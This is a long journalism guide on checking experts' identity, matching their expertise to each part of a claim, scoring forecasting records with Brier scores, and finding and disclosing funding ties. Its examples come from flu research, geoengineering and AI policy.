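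The simplest check is to find the employer's telephone number somewhere other than the email and ask for the person by name. For an academic, the reporter can compare the institution and dates on two papers with the biography. The reporter should then speak to the person live and ask about a detail of the work that the press release omits. Email isn't enough, since even a real expert may paste in a chatbot's answer. Video helps but is no longer proof of identity. In 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with faked colleagues.

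Reporters need to check the quotation as well as the person quoted. Tobitt reported that The New York Times printed an AI summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. Columbia Journalism Review described how Peter Vandermeersch, a fellow at the publisher Mediahuis, attributed invented quotations to eight commentators, academics and journalists. Of his 53 newsletter posts, 15 contained AI-generated or otherwise made-up quotations. Reporters should confirm with the speaker any quotation that doesn't come from their own notes or recordings.

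### Matching the person to the claim

Even a qualified virologist may be the wrong person to ask how often laboratory workers infect themselves. *Rethinking Expertise*, a 2007 book by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, helps explain why. It distinguishes contributory experts, who can do the work of a field and add to it, like a climate scientist who builds models, from interactional experts, who cannot do the work but can discuss it fluently because they have spent a long time among people who do. Everyone else is an outsider to that field, even if they are distinguished in another.

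Both kinds of expertise depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working alongside others and cannot get from textbooks alone. Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, his answers to technical questions passed for a physicist's. Few reporters will manage that, but Collins told Time that a journalist who talks to scientists enough can get "90% there with 10% of the effort".

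After splitting a claim into measurement, mechanism, forecast and judgement, a reporter can ask what kind of expert each part needs. In the flu case, someone who has run ferret experiments can speak to the measurement. Explaining the mechanism takes several people, because a virologist who understands how the virus spreads through the air may never have investigated an accident. Being good at lab work doesn't make someone good at forecasting the probability of a pandemic. Whether to ban the work is a judgement, and a scientist's opinion on it counts no more than any other citizen's.

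Expertise is harder to check when the claim is about advanced AI, because no one has practised the thing at issue. An engineer who trains large models is a contributory expert on training them, but nobody is a contributory expert on human extinction. Whether governments would notice in time that they were losing control of such a model is partly a question about institutions, and a historian of arms control may know more about that than the engineer does. "AI expert" in a headline doesn't distinguish between these people, so it helps to write what the person does, such as "who tests models for dangerous behaviour" or "who studies how companies adopt software".

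Collins and Evans also allow that people with no formal qualifications can be experts. After the Chernobyl disaster, sheep farmers in Wales noticed things about the fallout on their land that scientists long dismissed. AIDS activists in the United States taught themselves virology and trial statistics, then persuaded medical researchers to speed up access to the drug AZT. Each group knew things about a narrow subject that the credentialed experts did not.

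To sort people in this way, a reporter needs meta-expertise, the ability to judge who is an expert in a field without being one. Collins and Evans say the most reliable method is to have someone who knows more do the judging. Kai Kupferschmidt, who covers infectious diseases for the journal *Science*, told Time that he keeps calling people until he hears nothing new. He can't say which of ten virologists is best, but he can find out what the other nine think of something one of them has said. But people overrate their own expertise, and the reporter still has to decide who knows more than whom.

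Outsiders can check some of the signs themselves. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa cited a large scientific literature to justify withholding AZT from pregnant women with HIV. The papers existed, but Collins points out that anyone who searched a medical database could have seen that those critical of AZT were mostly old and that such papers had become very rare. Checking dates and citations requires little knowledge of biology. Reading the papers and picking a side is much riskier, because journals publish many bold claims that specialists quietly ignore, and an outsider cannot tell which. Asking a specialist whether anybody in the field uses the result is better.

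### Anderson's tests and Goldman's

Philosophers have argued for 25 years about how a layperson can tell whether to believe a source who is real and works in the right field. Two of their lists of criteria are useful in a newsroom.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers the more optimistic list. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with a high school education and a web browser can judge scientists on three points. One is expertise, which she ranks in eight steps. From lowest to highest, they are laypeople, people with a science degree, scientists with doctorates in other fields, people whose skills overlap with the subject (such as a statistician checking the statistics), people trained in the field, people who regularly publish in it, people whose findings colleagues build on, and the field's leaders. The weight a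 layperson gives their testimony should rise especially steeply over the top three steps.

Her second point is honesty. Conflicts of interest count against a source, as do past fraud, cherry-picked data, quotations out of context and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. The third, which she calls epistemic responsibility, means that a scientist answers to other people who know the subject. Bad signs include hiding data or methods, going to the press before colleagues, and promoting theories the public knows to be baseless or publishing alongside them.

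Another bad sign is repeating a claim after somebody has refuted it, without addressing the refutation. In Anderson's example, a man who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from four-legged animals to whales, and the man simply repeats his claim. Even a listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that he hasn't answered. If he had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong but passed this test, because it only checks whether someone responds to the refutation, not whether the response is any good.

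Once laypeople have picked out the trustworthy experts, Anderson advises them to look for a consensus among those experts in literature reviews, surveys of researchers and statements by scientific academies, and to suspend judgement until there is one.

The main objection to Anderson's list is that it fails where people most need it. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, observes that lasting disputes usually have people with excellent credentials on both sides. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent his name to campaigners who cast doubt on climate science. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are all in the top tier of Anderson's ranking, but they disagree about existential risk from AI. Readers can follow her advice and suspend judgement, but an editor still has to decide what to print by the deadline. Her tests of honesty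 and responsiveness work better than her ranking because a reporter can use them to distinguish between two equally eminent people.

The other list, which is older and more cautious, comes from Goldman's *Experts* (2001). It contains five kinds of evidence that could give a novice good reason to believe one of two rival experts, though Levy objects to all five.

| Goldman's evidence | What a reporter can look at | Levy's objection |
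|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether one expert rebuts the other's points and gets no rebuttal back | A practised debater can outshine a better scientist |
| Agreement from other experts | How many agree, and whether they reached the view separately | Only specialists can tell healthy reliance on colleagues from herding |
| Appraisal by people who judge expertise | Degrees, posts, prizes, colleagues' opinions | The novice now has to choose which appraisers to trust |
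| Interests and biases | Money, status, loyalty to a theory | Each side accuses the other, and judging whose incentives distort more takes expertise |
| Track record | Past predictions that anyone can now check | In lasting disputes, the sides also dispute what counts as success |

Goldman's treatment of agreement deserves a closer look, because news stories so often cite the number of people who signed something. Imagine an expert who endorses 80 per cent of the true claims she meets and 40 per cent of the false ones. Her endorsement is twice as likely if the claim is true, so a reporter who started at even odds should move to two to one, or about 67 per cent. If a second expert with the same record examines the evidence separately and agrees, the odds double again to four to one, or 80 per cent. In general, the second opinion multiplies the odds by this ratio:

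P(second agrees, given that the first endorses the claim and it is true) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first endorses the claim and it is false)

A follower who repeats whatever the first expert says would agree with them whether the claim is true or false. Both probabilities of agreement are then 1, so their ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many followers sign. The same holds for someone who follows the first expert only 40 per cent of the time, as long as the rate is the same for true and false claims. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not generally true and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail if the follower chose carefully whom to follow, because the choice itself would be some evidence that the first expert is good.

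When experts agree, a reporter needs to know how they came to agree. A reporter covering the *Lancet* statement on the origin of Covid-19 could have called three of its 27 signatories and asked what each had personally examined. Reporters can fairly ask the same of anyone who has signed a letter warning of extinction, or one calling such fears a distraction.

Levy argues more broadly that a novice who uses these lists to decide which expert is right is trespassing, much like a physicist who overrules virologists about viruses. Applying the tests properly takes expertise the novice lacks. He thinks that in practice people use them to extend trust they already have, so someone who trusts the wrong institutions will go on to trust the wrong experts. Kupferschmidt's method has this weakness too, because somebody has to choose the ten virologists.

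This objection is strong against a reporter who announces which side is right, but weaker against one who only decides whether someone is fit to quote on a given point. Levy accepts that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony, and a source who misquotes studies or won't share a method is worth filtering out even if the dispute remains unresolved. Newsrooms also can't avoid judging sources. The political philosopher Alfred Moore told Time that journalists act as meta-experts "no matter what you do", because they choose whom to feature and how to describe them.

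### What a forecasting record can show

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but everyone in Santa Fe that day will know. If someone's predictions keep coming true, an outsider can infer that they know something without understanding how they know it.

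The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied this idea to politics. From the mid-1980s he collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends, then compared the predictions with what happened. The average expert did about as well as chance. Accuracy was worst on longer-range questions, falling close to guessing by about five years ahead.

Around that average, accuracy varied with the experts' style of thinking. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's names for two styles. "Hedgehogs" explain everything with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many sources and change their minds more readily. The foxes forecast better. The hedgehogs did slightly worse than chance, and worse still within their own specialities. More famous experts also tended to be less accurate. Tetlock's explanation is that the media prefer hedgehogs because they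 tell clear, confident stories, so a producer who picks experts for how well they talk will tend to choose ones who forecast poorly.

To compare forecasters fairly, Tetlock used the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised in 1950. For each event, take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average over all the events. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. (Brier's original version doubles these numbers, so a reporter quoting a score should check which scale it uses.)

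Here are two invented forecasters, Marsh and Okoye, who each gave probabilities for the same five events.

| Event | Happened? | Marsh | Marsh's squared error | Okoye | Okoye's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state bans outdoor geoengineering tests | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| A company flies a test balloon | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| A journal publishes a disputed flu study | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 80% | 0.04 |
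| A ministry closes a flu laboratory | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 20% | 0.04 |
| An AI developer delays a model over safety | Yes | 10% | 0.81 | 40% | 0.36 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.33** | | **0.18** |

Both forecasters were on the right side of 50 per cent three times out of five. Marsh scores worse than a coin flip would because he was nearly certain both times he was wrong. That certainty would also make him the livelier guest. Five events are far too few to conclude much about real people, and two forecasters' scores are comparable only if their questions were equally hard.

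Forecasts of speculative risks are hard to score because even large disagreements can imply similar odds for the next decade. Suppose Marsh gives a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe between 2027 and 2100, Okoye gives 1 per cent, and both spread the risk evenly over the years. Marsh's estimate then implies a 98.6 per cent chance of no catastrophe in the first ten years, and Okoye's implies 99.9 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore favour Okoye's estimate by a factor of only about 1.01, even though the two differ tenfold on the danger.

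A reporter also can't assume that skill on short-range questions carries over. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that Tetlock helped to found, asked forecasters with excellent records how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Their average answer was 2.3 per cent, and AI specialists said 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, so the Brier scores were about 0.95 and 0.84. One question is weak evidence, but a good record on elections and wars evidently didn't prevent a bad miss about AI.

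Someone with a poor forecasting score can still be a useful source. Collins and Evans discuss economists who forecast inflation badly but still understand the economy better than anyone else. A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. If a virologist predicts a laboratory accident and the laboratory prevents it by replacing its equipment, her forecast is scored as wrong. A reporter can ask a source for forecasts about the steps leading to the predicted outcome, with dates and percentages, and keep them on file.

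### Four hard cases

Luc Montagnier shared a Nobel Prize for discovering HIV and later supported homeopathy and the idea that vaccines cause autism. Levy's definition of trespassing gives a workable test for prize-winners who speak outside their field. A physicist who reports what virologists have found is passing on testimony, but he is trespassing if he overrules them based on his own reading.

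A single claim can fall partly inside and partly outside a source's expertise. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten. He knew more than almost anyone about how computers recognise images but much less about the rest of a radiologist's job, and nine years later American hospitals were still short of radiologists. Prizewinning researchers can also make wrong predictions about their own field. In January 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 chatbots could correctly say what would happen to the object. These errors do not discredit what either man says about how neural networks learn, but they are a reason to ask both for evidence when they make predictions.

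Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no degree and did not attend high school, has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than 20 years. Anderson's ranking would put him on the bottom step with other laypeople. Yet professional researchers have argued with his work for much of that time, and some have built on it. For a self-taught specialist, that engagement is better evidence of expertise than whether they have a diploma. It makes Yudkowsky a reasonable source on the theory of how an AI system's goals might go wrong, but not an authority on the details of training a current model, which he has not done. Newsrooms should apply the same test to a self-taught blogger who thinks the danger is imaginary.

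A company scientist may be the only person who has studied an unreleased model. Unpublished methods count against a source in Anderson's tests, but the company may forbid publication, so the scientist can fail through no fault of their own. The reporter should ask what the scientist observed first-hand and which outsiders have seen the data. After the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise in July 2026, readers could compare Anthropic's account with the institute's count of the runs. Where no such comparison is possible, the reporter can say that only the company has seen the evidence. The same applies when the scientist is alarmed, since an unverifiable warning is no better supported than an unverifiable reassurance.

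Good forecasters change their forecasts when the evidence changes, so moving a date from 2027 to 2030 is not in itself a mark against a source, even if opponents call it a failed prediction. The reporter should check that the old forecast is still public and that the forecaster has given a reason for the change. The reporter should also check whether the revisions keep going in the same direction. A forecaster who is using evidence well can't predict the direction of her next revision, because if she could, she should already have made it. Someone who has pushed the date back by a year every year for five years is repeating the same mistake, and so is a sceptic who keeps bringing forward a date once described as centuries away. A fair score counts every forecast for as long as it stood, so that nobody gets full credit for switching to the right answer the day before the outcome is known.

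### One source through all four checks

In this invented example, a public relations agency emails a comment from Dr Ruth Callan, a virologist, on the morning that a laboratory publishes a new ferret study. Her comment reads: "This strain spreads through the air. There's a one in five chance of a laboratory-made pandemic within ten years, and governments should ban this research now."

The reporter rings the university named in the biography instead of using the telephone number in the email. The department confirms that Callan worked there but says she left in 2021, which the biography omitted, and gives the reporter an address for her. Two of her papers match the dates. The phone call with Callan confirms that she is real and improves the story, because she explains why the ferrets in the study may have caught the virus from shared bedding as well as from the air, a problem that neither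 the press release nor her emailed comment mentioned.

Her papers are about how flu viruses attach to cells in the airways, so she is a contributory expert on the first sentence of her comment. Her six years on a biosafety committee let her talk sensibly about accidents, but she has never investigated one or compiled the statistics. Her call for a ban is a judgement, which the reporter may print as her opinion.

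To check Callan's reliability, the reporter calls two virologists who support such experiments. Both say she is reliable on transmission but too pessimistic about accidents. One turns out to be her former co-author, so his praise is weaker evidence than it seemed. The reporter also finds a published exchange in which Callan accepted a critic's correction to one of her figures.

Her track record consists of six forecasts, none of them about laboratories. Each gave a 30 per cent chance that bird flu would infect people in a particular new country within a year, and this happened in one of the six cases. Her Brier score is 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 she would have scored by always saying 50 per cent, but worse than the 0.14 she would have scored by always saying 10 per cent.

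The reporter still has to check the one in five figure. Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate was a 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year. At that rate, about 22 laboratories would have to do such work for ten years to produce a one in five chance. At their lowest rate, it would take about 220. The reporter asks Callan how many laboratories she assumed. She says 40, then admits that she was counting high-containment flu laboratories in general, most of which don't do this work.

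The reporter drops the figure and keeps the point about the bedding. She asks a biosafety officer about accidents. She describes Callan as a virologist who left the university in 2021 and now runs a laboratory safety consultancy. She still has to find out who its clients are.

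## Finding and disclosing an expert's funding ties

When the reporter asks, Dr Callan names four clients of her consultancy. Two are flu laboratories that pay her to inspect their procedures, one makes the sealed cabinets in which scientists handle viruses, and one is a foundation that campaigns for stricter rules. Funding ties are grants, salaries, fees, shareholdings or donations that link a source to a party with a stake in the story. Callan's ties give her competing interests, because the ban she called for in her emailed comment could cost her the laboratories' fees, while tighter rules would increase cabinet sales.

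Newspapers have seldom told readers about experts' financial ties. Daniel Cook and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, examined 1,152 newspaper stories on scientific research from 2004 and 2005. Of these, 38 per cent named the research funder, but only 5 per cent mentioned financial ties of the people quoted. The team also checked 73 stories that mentioned no ties. In 27 per cent of them, the researchers had already declared a tie in a journal, where a reporter could have read it.

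### Six kinds of tie and where to look

| Tie | Where to look | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Staff pages, the affiliation on the latest paper, archived copies of old biographies | Who has paid you a salary in the past three years? Have you accepted a job you haven't started? |
| Shares or options | Stock-market filings for directors and large holders; Companies House for private British firms | Do you or your close family own part of any company this story affects? |
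| Consulting fees | Competing-interest statements in papers, court records of expert witnesses, the US Open Payments database for doctors | Who has paid you for advice, talks or testimony? |
| Research grants | Acknowledgements in papers, public grant databases, foundations' own lists of grants | Who pays for this work, and can they review it before you publish? |
| A think tank's donors | Annual reports, tax returns of the foundations that give to it | Who are your largest donors, and will you name them all? |
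| Paid advocacy | Lobbying registers, US Federal Election Commission records, the advertising libraries of Meta and Google | Is anyone paying you to say this or to spread it? |

American think tanks can usually keep their donors' names out of the public copy of their tax returns. Private foundations, however, must list the grants they make, so a reporter can search their returns for the think tank's name. No public register shows who owns shares in a private American company, which includes most AI start-ups, so the reporter has to ask the expert. It is also worth asking whether the shares come with conditions. In 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms, but the episode showed that owning shares can lead former employees to withhold criticism of a company as well as to praise it.

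A job title can also distract readers from an expert's funding. In 2011 The Wall Street Journal published an opinion piece about mercury pollution co-written by Willie Soon, whom it identified as a natural scientist from Harvard. Discover's *On Attribution, Global Warming and Disclosures*, quoting Reuters, noted that the newspaper did not disclose that Soon received most of his funding from the energy industry.

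### Daszak and the *Lancet* statement

The 27 signatories of the February 2020 *Lancet* statement on the origin of Covid-19 declared "no competing interests". U.S. Right to Know's *Scientist with conflict of interest leading Lancet COVID-19 Commission task force* reported, from emails the campaign group had obtained, that Peter Daszak had drafted the statement. His organisation, the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, had worked for years with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In one email he agreed that he and two other researchers with links to the institute should not sign, to distance themselves from the statement, but he later signed it. Four other signatories held positions with EcoHealth.

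A reporter could have found the main tie that same week. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lists its grants, including one to EcoHealth for work on bat coronaviruses, in a public database. Daszak and Wuhan researchers had also acknowledged the grant in scientific papers they wrote together.

*The Lancet* published an addendum 16 months later. The journal had invited all 27 authors to reconsider their declarations, according to Fox News, and Daszak expanded his. He wrote that his only pay was his salary from EcoHealth. *Science, not speculation, is essential*, the signatories' follow-up letter, includes the same declaration. In it, Daszak names the NIH and the US Agency for International Development as past funders of EcoHealth's work in China, and says that neither he nor the group had received money from the People's Republic. He also describes the research, including, in a passage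 quoted by Republic World (2021), "a small number of recombinant bat coronaviruses" that researchers made to study how such viruses enter cells. Daszak also withdrew from the work that the journal's Covid-19 commission was doing on the virus's origins.

If a reporter had asked Daszak in 2020 whether China paid him, he could truthfully have said no. His organisation, EcoHealth, had passed US government money to the Wuhan laboratory. He still had an interest, because a laboratory leak would have harmed a partner he had funded and his own organisation's grants and reputation. A reporter should therefore also ask sources whom they fund, whom they work with, and who would be harmed if they were wrong.

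Omitting the tie made the statement look more independent than it was, and the late correction gave people who already distrusted virologists a good reason to feel misled. But the undisclosed tie is not evidence that the virus escaped from a laboratory. When the addendum appeared, Times Higher Education's *Under-fire Lancet admits conflict of interest on lab-leak letter* (2021) noted that definitive proof of any explanation was still lacking.

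### Start-ups and philanthropists in geoengineering

The physicist David Keith is among the most quoted researchers on reflecting sunlight. In 2009 he founded Carbon Engineering, which developed machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Its investors included Bill Gates and Murray Edwards, a Canadian oil-sands financier. Keith and the climate scientist Ken Caldeira also helped distribute a research fund financed by Gates, some of which supported their own work. The Guardian reported these ties in February 2012, under a headline that described the scientists as lobbying for geoengineering. Keith later led a Harvard programme on solar geoengineering that relied heavily on private donors and published their names.

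A disclosure that Keith founded Carbon Engineering should say that the company sold carbon removal technology. If it says only that he founded a "geoengineering company", readers might conclude that he stood to profit from reflecting sunlight. A shareholder could gain if governments decided that reflecting sunlight was too dangerous and paid for carbon removal instead, or if they became keener on all kinds of climate intervention. Gates's research money is easier to interpret, because scientists who depend on grants for a subject have a reason to want it funded. A modeller on a government grant has the same incentive.

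Commercial ties to sunlight reflection itself are newer. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up that raised $60 million in 2025, is developing particles and the equipment to disperse them, and hopes to sell the system to governments. In 2024 it paid Janos Pasztor, a former UN climate official, to advise it on governance. Pasztor disclosed the work and gave his fee to a UN agency. Giving away the fee removed his personal gain, but a reporter who quotes him on regulating such companies should still mention that one of them hired him. Keith has argued publicly against for-profit development. Stardust's supporters could answer that scientists with philanthropic grants have their own reason to keep commercial rivals out.

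Opponents of the technology have funders too. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is affiliated with the German Green party and gets most of its money from the German state, has supported campaigns against geoengineering. A reporter who names Keith's donors but not the foundation would be treating the two sides differently.

### AI money on every side

Some of the best-known voices on AI risk have funding ties that match their opinions. Yann LeCun worked for Meta for more than a decade and then founded a company to build AI on a different design from today's chatbots, which he has long said are a dead end. Yoshua Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that raises donations to develop safer AI. Both men held their views before these ties existed, so the money did not create their opinions, but it does give each of them a reason not to change his mind.

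Employees of AI laboratories often hold shares or options whose value depends on the company's success, which gives them an obvious reason to play down danger. Critics also suspect them of having a reason to play it up, because talk of enormous power, even dangerous power, helps sell the product. A reporter can't tell from the shareholding alone which motive is at work, but can disclose the shareholding.

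Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the largest funders of research on AI risk. It has also funded work on pandemics and on reflecting sunlight, so sources on all three technologies can have ties to it. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and was unusually frank about its ties on its web page for the grant. It disclosed that Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them. The sister, Daniela Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. A reporter who quotes a Coefficient-funded researcher on Anthropic should mention that funding and Moskovitz's investment, whether the researcher praises the company or criticises it.

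Donors to AI-risk research mostly choose people who already agree with them. Critics of the field sometimes treat these grants as proof that donors bought its conclusions, but funding probably has a larger effect on how many researchers voice a concern. A funder can turn five worried researchers into 50 with salaries and a press officer, without changing anyone's mind. If a newsroom judges expert opinion by the number of voices, its judgment may therefore reflect the donor's budget.

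Political money is larger and harder to trace. Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a $100 million network of super PACs, which are American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but must name their donors. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) lists the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the AI company Perplexity among the network's backers. The network supports candidates friendly to the industry and opposes those it thinks would hold AI back.

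Its offshoot, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the group's plan for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies working for the group were also offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. One of the agencies had invited Lorenz to take part. *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, reproduces long extracts from the article. The suggested script included the line "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" Two influencers who post about family life, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, labelled their videos as advertisements but did not say who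 was paying. A reporter looking for an ordinary parent's opinion of AI could easily have quoted either of them.

Public First Action, on the other side, supports AI safeguards and funds its own super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that its only publicly disclosed donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that none of it went to influencing federal elections. Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, so that money must have come from other donors, whom it declined to name. Six people had given to the super PACs directly and so appear in public records. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. A reporter might call either of them about AI regulation, and could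 find their donations in the election records in a few minutes.

The industry's network was the more open of the two about its election money, because Leading the Future's super PAC named all its donors and did not route that money through an anonymous nonprofit. Transformer also noted that this openness had limits, since Perplexity, a government contractor that may not spend on elections, gave $100,000 through a technically separate entity.

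The Tech Oversight Project's headline called the network "OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded". OpenAI says it has given neither Leading the Future nor Build American AI any money or other support, and that Brockman gave in a personal capacity. The newsletter Obsolete, whose author has a critical book about the industry coming out, argues that this distinction is mostly for show, citing Brockman's $25 million, a WIRED report that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, "helped set up" the super PAC, and a text message in which Build American AI's director referred to OpenAI as a funder. OpenAI continued to deny being a funder. On this evidence, newsrooms can safely print "a group whose donors include OpenAI's president", but "OpenAI-funded" is still in dispute.

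### The UN's AI panel

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 people to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with Bengio as one of its two chairs. The members include a Google DeepMind executive and a Microsoft scientist, according to AFP's *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026). The panel's first report listed its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the eBay founder's Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report omitted the amounts and conditions of the funding and included no declarations of members' interests. They thought this was a good reason to publish the details, but not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. Among other bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes its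 experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps its own confidential and has a committee review them.

That September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. One such tie is public. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, has donated to Bengio's LawZero and led Anthropic's first large investment round. It isn't obvious which way such a tie would bias a scientist, because Tallinn gains if Anthropic prospers but has also spent years funding people who say that companies like it are dangerous. The DeepMind and Microsoft employees have a clearer and more direct tie, since companies with a direct stake in the panel's findings pay their salaries. An editor deciding how much prominence to give each tie should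 consider the salaries first.

### What people do with a disclosure

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. The 147 student participants were either advisers or estimators. An adviser examined a jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. Estimators and some advisers earned more for accuracy, while other advisers earned more the further the estimator's guess rose above the true value. For about half of these conflicted advisers, a note in large type under the suggestion disclosed the incentive to the estimator. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the averages for jars worth $18.16 on average.

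| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led the conflicted advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators trusted them a little less, but not enough to offset the increase. The estimators' average guess was almost exactly the true value, but individual guesses varied so widely that the typical error grew. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount what they said, and that some felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

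One weakness of the coin study is that people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. The team therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and the sale prices of four houses, which participants could judge better. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 on average without disclosure and $255,394 with it, while advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,500. A later replication again found that disclosure made advisers exaggerate more, but found little effect on the people they advised.

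Unlike these students, news sources have reputations to protect. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could also reduce bias where advisers felt that their profession put clients first. Still, asking for the source's estimate before asking about money can guard against the exaggeration and has no drawback for the reporter.

Readers' reactions to a disclosure depend heavily on how they come across it. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) gave economists and a representative sample of Americans short descriptions of research findings and asked how much they believed each one. They then revealed a randomly chosen conflict and asked again. Trust fell by 28 per cent on average. A $10,000 consulting fee cut it by 37 per cent and a $1 million fee by 44 per cent,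 so the size of the fee made only a modest difference. Because the researchers drew attention to each conflict and asked directly about its effect, the results probably show how readers react when they stop to think about a tie, which most don't do when reading the news.

A disclosure surrounded by other information can make readers trust a writer more. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports this effect from a field study and five experiments with blog posts that carried short, conspicuous disclosures. Readers apparently took the tie as a sign of expertise, and the effect weakened when they thought carefully about the disclosure. Many readers miss disclosures altogether. In a 2018 experiment by Michelle Amazeen and Bartosz Wojdynski with 738 American adults, fewer than one in ten recognised that a labelled advertisement made to look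 like a news article was advertising. In a more recent experiment reported by the University of Cambridge, disclosures helped people recognise a real ExxonMobil advertisement of this type, but only a separate warning about misleading techniques made them less susceptible to its claims.

None of these experiments tested a sentence about an expert's funding in a news story on AI, flu or the climate. But they suggest that "Callan, who has consulted for industry" is a poor disclosure, since a hurried reader may take it as a credential. Saying what the client stands to gain makes the conflict harder to miss. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side is another remedy. Reporters can do this by quoting someone without the tie on the same point, close by.

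### Does a tie discredit the claim?

The case for discounting anyone with a funding tie is that even honest experts can be biased. Oreskes et al. (2015) point out that scientists who say their funding did not influence them cannot know that, and neither can the people who rely on their results. Barrios and colleagues pooled reviews of medical research and found industry-sponsored studies 1.4 times as likely as others to report statistically significant results that favoured the sponsor.

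A funding tie bears on whether to take someone's word, but some claims can be checked independently. U.S. Right to Know, which published Daszak's emails, got much of its early money from the Organic Consumers Association, a group that campaigns against genetically modified food. That is a fair reason to be wary of the group's opinions on biotechnology, but it has no bearing on whether Daszak wrote the emails, which other people could check. The *Lancet* statement cited published analyses of the virus's genome, which any qualified scientist could examine whatever Daszak's interests were. But it also said that scientists "overwhelmingly conclude" that the virus came from wildlife. The missing disclosure mattered for that claim because readers had to take the signatories' word for it.

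This reply is partly right, but funders also influence which evidence exists. A company can pay for ten studies and publish three, and each of the three may survive checking. The medical figures suggest that bias is worst where researchers have the most freedom. Among observational studies, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times higher with industry sponsorship. The gap was much smaller among randomised trials, which fix more choices in advance. A company may also withhold evidence that others could otherwise check. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust fell by 52 per cent when a company that supplied the data kept the right to review the paper, and rose by 12 per cent when it waived that right.

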